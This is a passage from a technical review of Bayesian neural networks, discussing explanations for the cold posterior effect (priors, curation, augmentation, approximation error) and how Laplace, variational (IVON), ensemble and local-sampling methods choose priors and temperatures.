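and replacing the last factor with $(\max_k p_k)^{1/T-1}$ removes its dependence on the label. The result is the ordinary likelihood times a prior that rewards confidence. It equals the cold likelihood on every training image that the network classifies correctly. The paper reports that this posterior has too many local peaks to sample in practice.

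Both priors depend on the training images, so adding an unlabelled image changes them. This makes sense if people selected the images for clarity, though it would be odd for a general belief about functions. In Aitchison's model, keeping an image in the dataset contributes the factor $\sum_k p_k^S$, which also depends only on the image and is largest for confident predictions. The confidence prior and the curation model therefore encode nearly the same assumption, that an image in the dataset is probably unambiguous.

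### A poor prior on the weights

Widening the Gaussian prior doesn't provide this confidence. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* varied the prior's scale for ResNet-20 and found that wide priors produced confident networks before training, but that every posterior at $T=1$ had low confidence. This agrees with Wenzel and colleagues, who found a best temperature below 1 at every prior variance they tried. The prior's scale is therefore unlikely to be the problem, but its Gaussian shape or its assumption of independent weights could still be wrong.

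Fortuin and colleagues tested both possibilities with batch-based sampling. In fully connected networks, the heavy-tailed priors that improved predictions also removed or reversed the cold posterior effect. Temperatures above 1 made predictions worse, so $T=1$ was close to the best setting. For these networks, the Gaussian prior seems to be a cause of the cold posterior effect.

In convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors also reduced the cold posterior effect, but only because they made colder posteriors predict worse. The Bayes posterior ($T=1$) performed about equally well under all the priors. Cooling improved predictions under Gaussian priors and worsened them under heavy-tailed ones. Priors with correlated weights, which predicted better in ResNet-20, made the cold posterior effect larger because they helped most at low temperatures. A best temperature of 1 is therefore not enough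 to show that a prior is good, and improving the prior may not bring the best temperature closer to 1.

Noci and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the roles of curation, augmentation and the prior. According to *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, they found that the cold posterior effect grew stronger when they trained on smaller subsets of a dataset. The prior has more influence when there are fewer labels, so this result suggests that the prior contributes to the effect. Curation alone would not obviously explain the change, because a subset of CIFAR-10 is just as carefully labelled as the whole.

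Reinforcement learning provides a test without human labels or augmentation. In deep Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward of each action. Training reduces the temporal difference error, the gap between the current estimate and the sum of the reward just received and the estimate for the next state. Bayesian versions usually assume that these errors are Gaussian. In *Priors Matter*, Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) ran a Bayesian agent of this kind on four simplified Atari games at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even on the game for which they had tuned the other settings at $T=1$.

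They then changed the prior. A heavier-tailed Laplace prior improved the scores at $T=1$. A prior fitted to the weights of agents trained on other tasks improved them further and almost closed the gap between $T=1$ and $T=0$ in three of the four games. The better priors made little difference at $T=0$, where the method searches for the MAP estimate. So in this setting, unlike in the convolutional networks, the gap shrank because the Bayes posterior improved.

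The Gaussian likelihood was wrong as well. In all 19 environments that van der Vaart and colleagues tested, the errors of trained agents differed significantly from a Gaussian. When they replaced the Gaussian with a distribution fitted to each game's actual errors, $T=1$ beat $T=0$ in three of four games, and in the fourth the agent learned nothing. But every agent with a fitted likelihood scored well below the agents for which only the prior was changed. The researchers suspect that the sharply peaked likelihoods made optimisation difficult. If so, the reversal is weak evidence about which posterior is more accurate. Game scores also measure prediction quality only indirectly, because the agent's uncertainty affects which actions it tries and so which data it collects.

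### Errors in the approximate posterior

Cooling can also correct for an algorithm that spreads its samples too widely. In the one-weight network, Langevin dynamics with a step size of 0.1 produces samples with a variance of 0.23 instead of 0.2, and setting $T=7/8$ would bring it back to 0.2. Noise from random batches increases the spread further. Aitchison points out that very small batches strengthened the cold posterior effect in Wenzel and colleagues' experiments on film reviews. On CIFAR-10, batch size mattered little, so he agrees with them that batch noise there is probably not the main cause.

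Variational inference can create a much larger error. The mean-field version approximates the posterior with an independent distribution for each weight, usually a Gaussian. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove that in linear regression this approximation overstates uncertainty for predictions on inputs like the training data. They also prove that it understates uncertainty about the weights, as textbook accounts would suggest.

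The proof is short. Let $V$ be the exact posterior covariance and $\tilde V$ the mean-field one, and let $X$ be the matrix of training inputs, one per row. With prior variance $s^2$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$,

$$V^{-1} = \frac{1}{s^2}I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X .$$

The best mean-field variance for weight $j$ is $1/(V^{-1})_{jj}$, so $\mathrm{tr}(V^{-1}\tilde V)$ equals the number of weights, as does $\mathrm{tr}(V^{-1}V)$. Subtracting the two and substituting for $V^{-1}$ gives

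$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(X^\top X(\tilde V - V)\big) = \frac{1}{s^2}\big(\mathrm{tr}\,V - \mathrm{tr}\,\tilde V\big) \ge 0 .$$

The right-hand side is positive because mean-field inference underestimates the variance of the individual weights. The left-hand side is proportional to the extra predictive variance summed over the training inputs, so the predictions at those inputs are too uncertain overall.

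For example, suppose the noise and prior variances are both 1, and all 100 training inputs are the same unit vector, with one entry per weight and all entries equal. The table compares the variance of the network's output for that input and for an orthogonal one.

| Weights | Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Same as training | 0.0099 | 0.0196 | 0.50 |
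| 2 | At right angles | 1 | 0.0196 | 51 |
| 1,024 | Same as training | 0.0099 | 0.911 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | At right angles | 1 | 0.911 | 1.1 |

With 1,024 weights, the approximation barely reflects the 100 observations. The data determine only the sum of the weights, and a method that treats each weight separately can't represent that knowledge. Cooling to $T=0.011$ gives the exact forecast for familiar inputs but makes the forecast for unfamiliar ones far too confident.

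Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern on real regression datasets with 500 fixed nonlinear features. On ordinary test data, temperatures below 1 brought the approximation closest to the exact posterior, but on unfamiliar test data the best temperature was always higher, and often above 1. These results are compatible with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that cooling to 0.001 helped on noisy handwritten digits, because Odgers and colleagues measured closeness to the exact posterior, and the exact posterior itself predicted poorly on noisy digits.

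In this linear setting, the prior and likelihood are correct and there is no augmentation, so approximation error alone can produce a cold posterior effect. The evidence for neural networks is still preliminary. Odgers and colleagues fitted two networks to a sine curve with a mean-field method, and the network with 512 units per layer had much wider error bars than the one with 16.

In networks with more than one layer, mean-field inference can lose the mean prediction as well as the variance. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (October 2026) analyse a linear network with $H$ hidden units. The mean prediction depends on the product of input and output weights, and moving those weights away from the prior incurs a penalty that grows as $\sqrt{H}$. The improvement in fit stays the same as $H$ grows, so beyond a certain width the best approximation does not depend on the data. Tempering multiplies the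 penalty by $T$, so $T$ must fall as $1/\sqrt{H}$ to recover the mean. The variance comes from all $H$ units, each of which the data affect only slightly, and recovering it requires $T$ to fall as $1/H$.

The table shows the wide-network limits for the network's output at one test input in their simulation, with the constants chosen to match the exact posterior where possible.

| Method | Mean | Variance |
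|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| Mean-field, $T=1$ | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mean-field, $T$ proportional to $1/\sqrt H$ | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Mean-field, $T$ proportional to $1/H$ | 2.05 | 0.25 |

At the temperature that gives the right variance, the mean overshoots to the least-squares value of 2.05, as if there were no prior. Zhang and Randrianarisoa prove that no schedule in which $T$ falls as a power of the width recovers both the mean and the variance. They temper only the likelihood and leave the cold version, which also tempers the prior, as an open question. In linear regression, Odgers and colleagues prefer the cold version because it leaves the mean unchanged.

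In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (November 2026), Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin compared seven approximate methods and also varied the prior. For a given method and dataset, the results under Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors were nearly the same at every temperature, although the last three have much heavier tails. Changing the method made a much larger difference, for example between mean-field methods and those that push several networks apart. Pushing the networks' predictions apart instead of their weights made the results slightly more sensitive to temperature.

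This is consistent with Fortuin and colleagues' finding that heavy tails helped fully connected networks. They found this using sampling, and in their additional tests with mean-field inference the prior made little difference either. An approximation that can't represent the posterior well may obscure the advantages of a better prior. The 2026 study fixed each prior's scale, tried no correlated priors and chose settings by validation accuracy, so its conclusion applies to simple priors under computationally practical methods.

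### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these explanations can be true together, because each describes a different way for the samples at $T=1$ to fit the data too loosely. Their effects can also multiply. If overestimating the noise level makes $T=1/5$ best in the one-weight network, and the sampler also doubles the variance, the best temperature becomes $T=1/10$. We can't tell from the best temperature alone how much each error contributed.

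Curation, overestimated label noise and the lack of a confident prior are largely the same explanation in different terms. In each, the standard model assumes more ambiguity than the dataset contains, which is consistent with the reversal under random labels. Augmentation can add to this problem by weakening the evidence from each version of an image. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the comparison with and without augmentation suggests that adding it was what made sharpening helpful, since $T=1$ already fitted closely enough without augmentation.

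These explanations are compatible, but none of them accounts for every case. Augmentation can't explain the benefit of sharpening in Q-learning, and curation can't explain why cooling hurt on unaugmented CIFAR-10. The benefit can also occur with the correct prior, as in mean-field regression, and without approximation error, as in exact Gaussian process regression when the assumed noise is too high.

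The best temperature for new data also depends on why sharpening helps. If it helps because the training and test images were both curated, it may not help on ordinary photographs. If it helps because it compensates for a mean-field approximation, familiar inputs need a lower temperature and unfamiliar ones may need a higher one. A temperature tuned on a benchmark's validation images could therefore make predictions worse on other data.

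## How do methods built on the correspondence handle the gaps?

Many practical methods treat part of an ordinary training run as Bayesian inference. But the trained weights may not be a MAP estimate, weight decay may not correspond to a prior, and the best temperature may not be 1. So users of these methods usually pick a prior variance or temperature that works well instead of deriving it from the training settings.

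### Fitting a Gaussian to the trained weights

The Laplace approximation needs the whole correspondence, including the claim that training finds the MAP estimate. It assumes that the summed penalised loss $nL$ is roughly quadratic around the trained weights $\hat w$:

$$nL(w) \approx nL(\hat w) + \tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^\top\Big(H + \tfrac{1}{s^2}I\Big)(w-\hat w).$$

Here $H$ contains the second derivatives of the summed per-sample losses, and $I/s^2$ comes from the Gaussian prior. There is no linear term because the slope is zero at a minimum. Exponentiating the negative of this expression gives

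$$p(w\mid D) \approx \mathcal N\Big(\hat w,\; \big(H+\tfrac{1}{s^2}I\big)^{-1}\Big).$$

In the one-weight network with four labels, $H = 4$ and $s^2 = 1$, so the variance is $1/5$, which is exact. In a direction that the data don't constrain, $H$ is zero and the variance is $s^2$. The choice of prior variance therefore matters most for inputs unlike the training data.

For a large network, $H$ has too many entries to compute in full. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) describes versions that need less computation, which keep only the diagonal of $H$, keep a factorised block for each layer, or apply the method to the last layer alone. (The paper's curvature formula has a minus sign before the prior term that should be a plus, since a Gaussian prior adds curvature.) Many users also replace the network with its linear approximation around $\hat w$, so the prediction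 stays centred on the trained network's output and the Gaussian only adds error bars.

Some users take $s^2$ from the training recipe. For example, *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) interprets a pretrained model's weight decay as a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\lambda$. This is correct for a summed loss with a true L2 penalty. For the earlier language model, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $10^{12}$ tokens, this formula would give a variance of 10, while the conversion for an averaged loss gives $10^{-11}$. If the model was trained with AdamW, neither number describes a prior. Daxberger and colleagues report that tuning the prior variance after training, either on held-out data or by maximising the marginal likelihood, usually helps.

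### MacKay's criterion and its critics

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed labels, averaged over weights drawn from the prior. MacKay chose the strength of weight decay by maximising it. Under the Laplace approximation, it is

$$\log p(D\mid s^2) \approx \log p(D\mid\hat w) - \frac{\lVert\hat w\rVert^2}{2s^2} - \frac12\log\det\big(I+s^2H\big).$$

The second term penalises a prior too narrow for the trained weights, and the third penalises a prior much wider than the posterior. Setting the derivative with respect to $s^2$ to zero gives

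$$s^2 = \frac{\lVert\hat w\rVert^2}{k}, \qquad k = \sum_j \frac{h_j}{h_j+1/s^2},$$

where the $h_j$ are the curvatures of $H$ along its principal directions. A sharply curved direction adds nearly 1 to $k$ and a flat one adds nearly 0, so $k$ is roughly the number of directions that the data determine.

MacKay alternated between training the network and updating the prior. In the one-weight network, training with $s^2=1$ gives a weight of 1.6, and the formula then gives $s^2 = 2.79$. Retraining moves the weight to 1.84, the next update gives $s^2 = 3.60$, and repeating these steps converges to a weight of 1.875 and a prior variance of 3.75. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* points out that users of large networks normally update the prior once and don't retrain. In the one-weight network, that would leave the weight at 1.6, although the MAP estimate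 under the new prior is 1.84.

A more serious problem in large networks is that $\hat w$ is usually not a minimum under the old prior either. The same paper therefore finds the minimum for the linear approximation of the network, which always has one, and uses those weights in the marginal likelihood formula. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a 50-layer classifier, choosing the prior at the trained weights gave a test log loss of 0.57, choosing it at the linear model's minimum gave 0.19, and a further simplification gave 0.11. The networks' own outputs were the same in every case, so the differences came entirely from the error bars. In smaller networks, training for longer did not bring the two methods closer together.

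Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that the chosen prior can change even when the network's function does not. For a network that outputs $c\,\max(0, ax)$, with $a=c=1$, one training input at $x=1$ and noise variance 1, their formula gives a prior variance of 2.4. Multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $c$ by 10 leaves every output unchanged but raises the chosen variance to 100, and the variance of the output at $x=1$ rises from 0.83 to 1.00. They fix this by first rescaling each hidden unit to a standard balance between incoming and outgoing weights, so that functionally identical networks get identical error bars. But in the original coordinates, the prior depends on the trained weights, so nobody could have specified it before training.

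Even an exact marginal likelihood may be the wrong criterion. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, write it as a product of successive forecasts:

$$p(D) = p(y_1)\,p(y_2\mid y_1)\cdots p(y_n\mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}).$$

The early forecasts depend mostly on the prior. They count as much as the later ones, though only the later ones resemble forecasts for new data. In the one-weight network, a prior variance of a million makes the labels about 300 times less probable than a variance of 3.75 does. But the two posteriors are nearly the same, with means of 2.00 and 1.875 and variances of 0.25 and 0.23.

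Lotfi and colleagues also show that the Laplace estimate penalises wide priors too heavily when the posterior has several peaks. In their example, the data depend on $\sin w$, so a wider prior includes more equally good values of $w$ and the true marginal likelihood stays about constant. The Laplace estimate counts only one peak, so it keeps falling as the prior widens. Lotfi and colleagues propose leaving the first forecasts out of the product, and find that the remaining ones predict generalisation better.

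Supporters of the criterion are more optimistic. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that even an approximate marginal likelihood reflects a model's quality and needs no validation data. This is an advantage when labels are scarce. With enough held-out labels, one can tune $s^2$ directly for predictive performance, but $s^2$ is then an ordinary tuning parameter rather than a statement of belief.

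### Training a distribution over weights

Variational training uses the likelihood and the prior but doesn't require training to find the MAP estimate. It searches for a distribution $q$ that minimises

$$\beta\,\mathbb E_q\big[\hat L(w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $\hat L$ is the average loss without the penalty. As shown earlier, the best $q$ of any shape is the generalised posterior. In practice, $q$ is usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, which causes the variance errors discussed in the previous section.

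People often fix $\beta$ at $n$ and instead give the Kullback-Leibler term a weight below 1, which tempers the likelihood. This weakens the penalty for moving $q$ away from the prior, so $q$ becomes narrower and fits the training data more closely.

The largest networks trained this way use an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced. It stores a mean $m$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each weight. Leaving out momentum and small corrections, each step works as follows:

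1. Draw weights $w = m + \sigma z$, where $z$ is standard normal noise, and compute the gradient $g$ of the average loss on a batch.
2. Estimate the curvature from $g\,(w-m)/\sigma^2$. If the gradient tends to grow as the noise pushes the weight up, the loss curves upwards. A running average of these estimates gives $h$.
3. Update the mean and variance:

$$m \leftarrow m - \eta\,\frac{g+\delta m}{h+\delta}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\beta(h+\delta)}.$$

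Here $\delta$ is the weight decay. IVON divides the decay and the gradient by the same quantity, so if $m$ settles, it settles where the average gradient plus $\delta m$ is zero. This is the condition set by a Gaussian prior with variance $1/(\beta\delta)$. IVON thus avoids the problem that AdamW's decay isn't the gradient of any fixed log-prior.

That prior variance also depends on $\beta$, so raising $\beta$ with $\delta$ fixed narrows the prior and produces a cold posterior. To get a tempered posterior instead, one has to divide $\delta$ by the same factor.

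Shen and colleagues set $\beta$ to the number of training examples, $n$, except when fine-tuning on small datasets. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) calls $\beta = n$ a common choice. In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) treat $\beta$ as an inverse temperature to tune and describe $10^9$ as a common value. How cold a posterior this gives depends on whether $n$ counts solutions or tokens. Their first training stage used about two million worked solutions, so $10^9$ would count each solution 500 times. If the loss is an average over tokens and each solution has 500 tokens, $10^9$ equals $n$.

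In their second stage, the models learned from rewards for correct answers to about 17,000 mathematics problems. The loss in this stage isn't a log-likelihood, and the model generates its own training data, so no value of $\beta$ gives a Bayes posterior. The method uses noise in the weights to make the model try more varied solutions. The best version raised average accuracy from 43.0% to 44.0% for one 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.4% to 46.9% for another. These gains support using the noise for exploration, whether or not it describes belief well.

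In supervised training, much of IVON's benefit doesn't come from averaging either. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network reached 75.2% accuracy with AdamW, 76.6% with SGD and 77.3% using only IVON's mean weights. Averaging predictions over 64 samples raised this to 77.5%. Averaging did more for calibration, lowering the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.5% to 2.2%. With a 773-million-parameter GPT-2, IVON reached a perplexity of 12.6, compared with 13.0 for AdamW. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so lower is better.)

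IVON was one of the variational methods that did worst in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, which searched only a few settings for each method. The two results don't directly conflict, but they suggest that IVON's advantage depends on tuning.

*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) compares IVON with the Laplace approximation on a 3-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives averages over six reasoning datasets.

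| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gap between confidence and accuracy (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| AdamW, then Laplace with factorised blocks | 79.2 | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| AdamW, then Laplace with a diagonal | 76.4 | 19.9 | 0.69 |
| IVON, mean weights | 80.8 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON, average of 10 samples | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |

Both methods greatly improved the predicted probabilities. Using a Laplace Gaussian that ignored correlations between weights reduced accuracy and left confidence as poorly calibrated as before. The IVON results also include a step outside the variational objective, in which Cong and colleagues set the 10% of weights with the highest posterior variance to zero after training. The data constrain these weights least, and a MAP estimate would also put them near zero. Cong and colleagues also describe lowering $\beta$ after training to get more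 varied outputs, which makes the sampled distribution wider than the trained one.

### Deep ensembles as samples from the posterior

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks, without using curvature or fitting a distribution. On the Bayesian reading, each network represents one region of the posterior, and the average approximates the posterior predictive. The main argument for this reading, which Lotfi and colleagues summarise from Wilson and Izmailov, is that averaging helps most when networks at different peaks of the posterior compute different functions. An ensemble can reach several peaks, whereas a Laplace or IVON Gaussian describes one. In the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the ensemble's predictions were closer to the reference than those of variational inference, which gives this reading some empirical support.

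Critics object that nothing in the training procedure makes an ensemble's networks follow the posterior distribution. In the one-weight network, every member of an ensemble converges to 1.6, so the ensemble's forecast is as overconfident as the MAP estimate's. If the loss has two valleys, the share of networks in each depends on how many starting points lead there, so a valley with 90% of the posterior probability could end up with only half of the networks.

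Weight decay can make an ensemble a worse approximation to the posterior. In the earlier example, the network has two weights and one training input, $(1,0)$. Under the posterior, the output for a new input $(1,3)$ has variance 9.5, of which 9 comes from the second weight, which the data don't constrain. If the initial weights are drawn from the prior and training uses no decay, the second weight never moves, so the ensemble keeps that weight's contribution of 9. With decay, the second weight shrinks to zero in every network and the ensemble has no spread. The L2 penalty is supposed to represent the prior, but here it removes the variation that the prior should contribute.

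One response is to add a force that pushes the networks apart. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* describes such a method, due to D'Angelo and Fortuin, which updates each network by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\Big[\nabla\log p(w_i\mid D) - \nabla\log\rho(w_i)\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the ensemble's own members. The first term moves a network towards a peak, and the second moves it away from crowded regions. The two cancel everywhere only when $\rho$ is the posterior. An ordinary ensemble leaves out the second term.

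$\rho$ has to be estimated from a few networks in a space with perhaps millions of dimensions, and the user chooses the distance at which the networks repel each other. Distance between weights is also a poor measure of how much two networks differ in function, so some versions push the networks' predictions apart instead. In theory, repulsion makes an ensemble more like a posterior, but the guarantee is weak with so few networks.

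### Sampling near the trained weights

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, use a posterior that doesn't depend on weight decay. They sample from

$$p_{\text{local}}(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\beta\hat L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-\hat w\rVert^2\Big).$$

The Gaussian is centred on the trained weights, and $\gamma$ controls how far the samples can move from them. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gaussian as a soft constraint that keeps the samples local. Using this Gaussian removes the need to convert weight decay into a prior variance. The method also doesn't assume that SGD samples from the posterior or that one sampler can explore all of its peaks.

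One use is to estimate the local learning coefficient $\kappa$ from singular learning theory. According to *From Global to Local*, the usual estimator is

$$\hat\kappa = \beta\Big(\mathbb E\big[\hat L(w)\big] - \hat L(\hat w)\Big),$$

so it measures how much the loss rises when the weights move randomly around $\hat w$. At a minimum where the loss has curvature $a_j$ in each direction, the result is

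$$\hat\kappa = \frac12\sum_j \frac{\beta a_j}{\beta a_j+\gamma},$$

which is half of MacKay's count $k$, with $\gamma$ in place of $1/s^2$. A direction counts fully if the loss constrains it much more tightly than the Gaussian does.

The estimate therefore depends on $\beta$ and $\gamma$. In theory, $\beta$ should be proportional to $n/\log n$, which corresponds to a temperature of about 14 for a million examples. At that setting, a direction with curvature 0.0001 adds 0.44 to the estimate if $\gamma = 1$, but only 0.03 if $\gamma = 100$. The theory doesn't determine $\gamma$, because it assumes a bounded neighbourhood instead of a Gaussian, so comparing networks or stages of training at the same settings is safer than interpreting one estimate on its own.

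The trained weights also need to be a minimum of the loss without the penalty. Weight decay can prevent this, even though it doesn't appear in the formula. The one-weight network's true coefficient is 0.5. With $\beta=4$ and $\gamma=1$, centring the Gaussian on the maximum-likelihood weight of 2 gives an estimate of 0.40. Centring it on the MAP weight of 1.6 gives only 0.09, because many samples move to weights with a lower loss. The same problem arises when researchers study a partly trained network, and the estimate can then be negative.

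*From Global to Local* compared five samplers by how well they recovered known coefficients, in tests that included models with about 100 million parameters. The most accurate was a form of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics that adapts its step size to each weight.

Researchers also use local samples to calculate susceptibilities, which measure how a network would respond to a small change in its training data. Let $t$ be a setting of the data distribution, $L_t$ the expected loss under it, and $\phi(w)$ some property of the network, such as its loss on one kind of example. The susceptibility is

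$$\chi = \frac1\beta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,\mathbb E\big[\phi(w)\big] \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\Big(\phi(w),\,\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial t}(w)\Big).$$

A negative covariance means that weights with a higher $\phi$ tend to benefit from the change in the data. Since the covariance comes from the local samples, it also depends on $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

Hitchcock and colleagues tested whether susceptibilities can guide the choice of training data. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer on 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of occupied cells runs from bottom to top. The susceptibilities suggested that the network would learn this rule more easily from grids with fewer occupied cells. When the researchers retrained it on data weighted towards such grids, it learned the rule faster. Retraining is a good test because it doesn't require the local distribution to be the true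 posterior.

### Weight decay and uncertainty in language models

For most large language models, outsiders can't compute the Laplace approximation's curvature because they don't have the training data. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, avoid the curvature by assuming that the posterior is isotropic, meaning that it has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If $g$ is the gradient of a predicted probability with respect to the weights, then

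$$\mathrm{Var}\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big] \approx g^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(w)\,g = \sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

Methods built on the correspondence use the squared gradient norm, $\lVert g\rVert^2$, to measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the right weights. Computing this norm requires only one backward pass through the model.

Part of their justification is that weight decay "imposes an isotropic Gaussian prior". They add that fine-tuning a language model needs only a few directions in weight space, and infer that the prior determines the posterior in all the others.

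The first step doesn't hold for AdamW, the usual optimiser for these models, because even the Gaussian prior closest to its decay has a different variance for each weight. The argument would also determine $\sigma^2$, which should be close to the prior variance of $1/(n\lambda)$ in nearly every direction. But Grünefeld and colleagues leave $\sigma^2$ unknown and call its calibration an open problem.

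Isotropy also depends on how one writes the weights. For the network $c\,\max(0,ax)$ at $x=1$, the squared gradient norm of the output is $a^2+c^2$. The rescaling in Pal and Rai's example raises this norm from 2 to 100 without changing any prediction. Transformers allow similar rescalings, for example between the value and output matrices of an attention head.

Their other arguments don't depend on weight decay. One is that estimating the curvature from the wrong data can be worse than ignoring it. They trained a small language model to sort newsgroup posts by topic and ranked test posts by uncertainty using the curvature from all the training data. Ignoring the curvature by assuming equal variances gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.98 with this one, while using curvature from posts on a single subject gave 0.92 to 0.96. They also compared $\lVert g\rVert^2$ with Hamiltonian Monte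 Carlo on small synthetic problems. The rank correlations in classification ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. On a nonlinear regression problem, the correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for the Laplace approximation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo requires an explicit prior, so these tests show how well the approximation works for a given prior, but not which prior AdamW implies.

They then used the estimates to predict whether four language models had answered questions correctly. The table gives the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, so 0.50 is chance. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.

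| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic, $\lVert g\rVert^2$ | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric, $p(1-p)$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Most of the signal came from the aleatoric score, which is computed from the model's output probabilities alone, without a posterior. Adding the gradient norm gave a statistically significant improvement on TruthfulQA but not on TriviaQA. The epistemic score was more useful for some models than others, reaching 0.63 on TruthfulQA for Microsoft's Phi-4.

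The unknown $\sigma^2$ cancels in rankings of a single model's answers, but not in comparisons between models. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on the scores from three models and tested it on the fourth. It did no better than chance, even after they adjusted for the size of each model's weights. They suggest the gradient norm is still useful as a measure of how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the weights. That interpretation requires no prior and fits their results better than the argument from weight decay.
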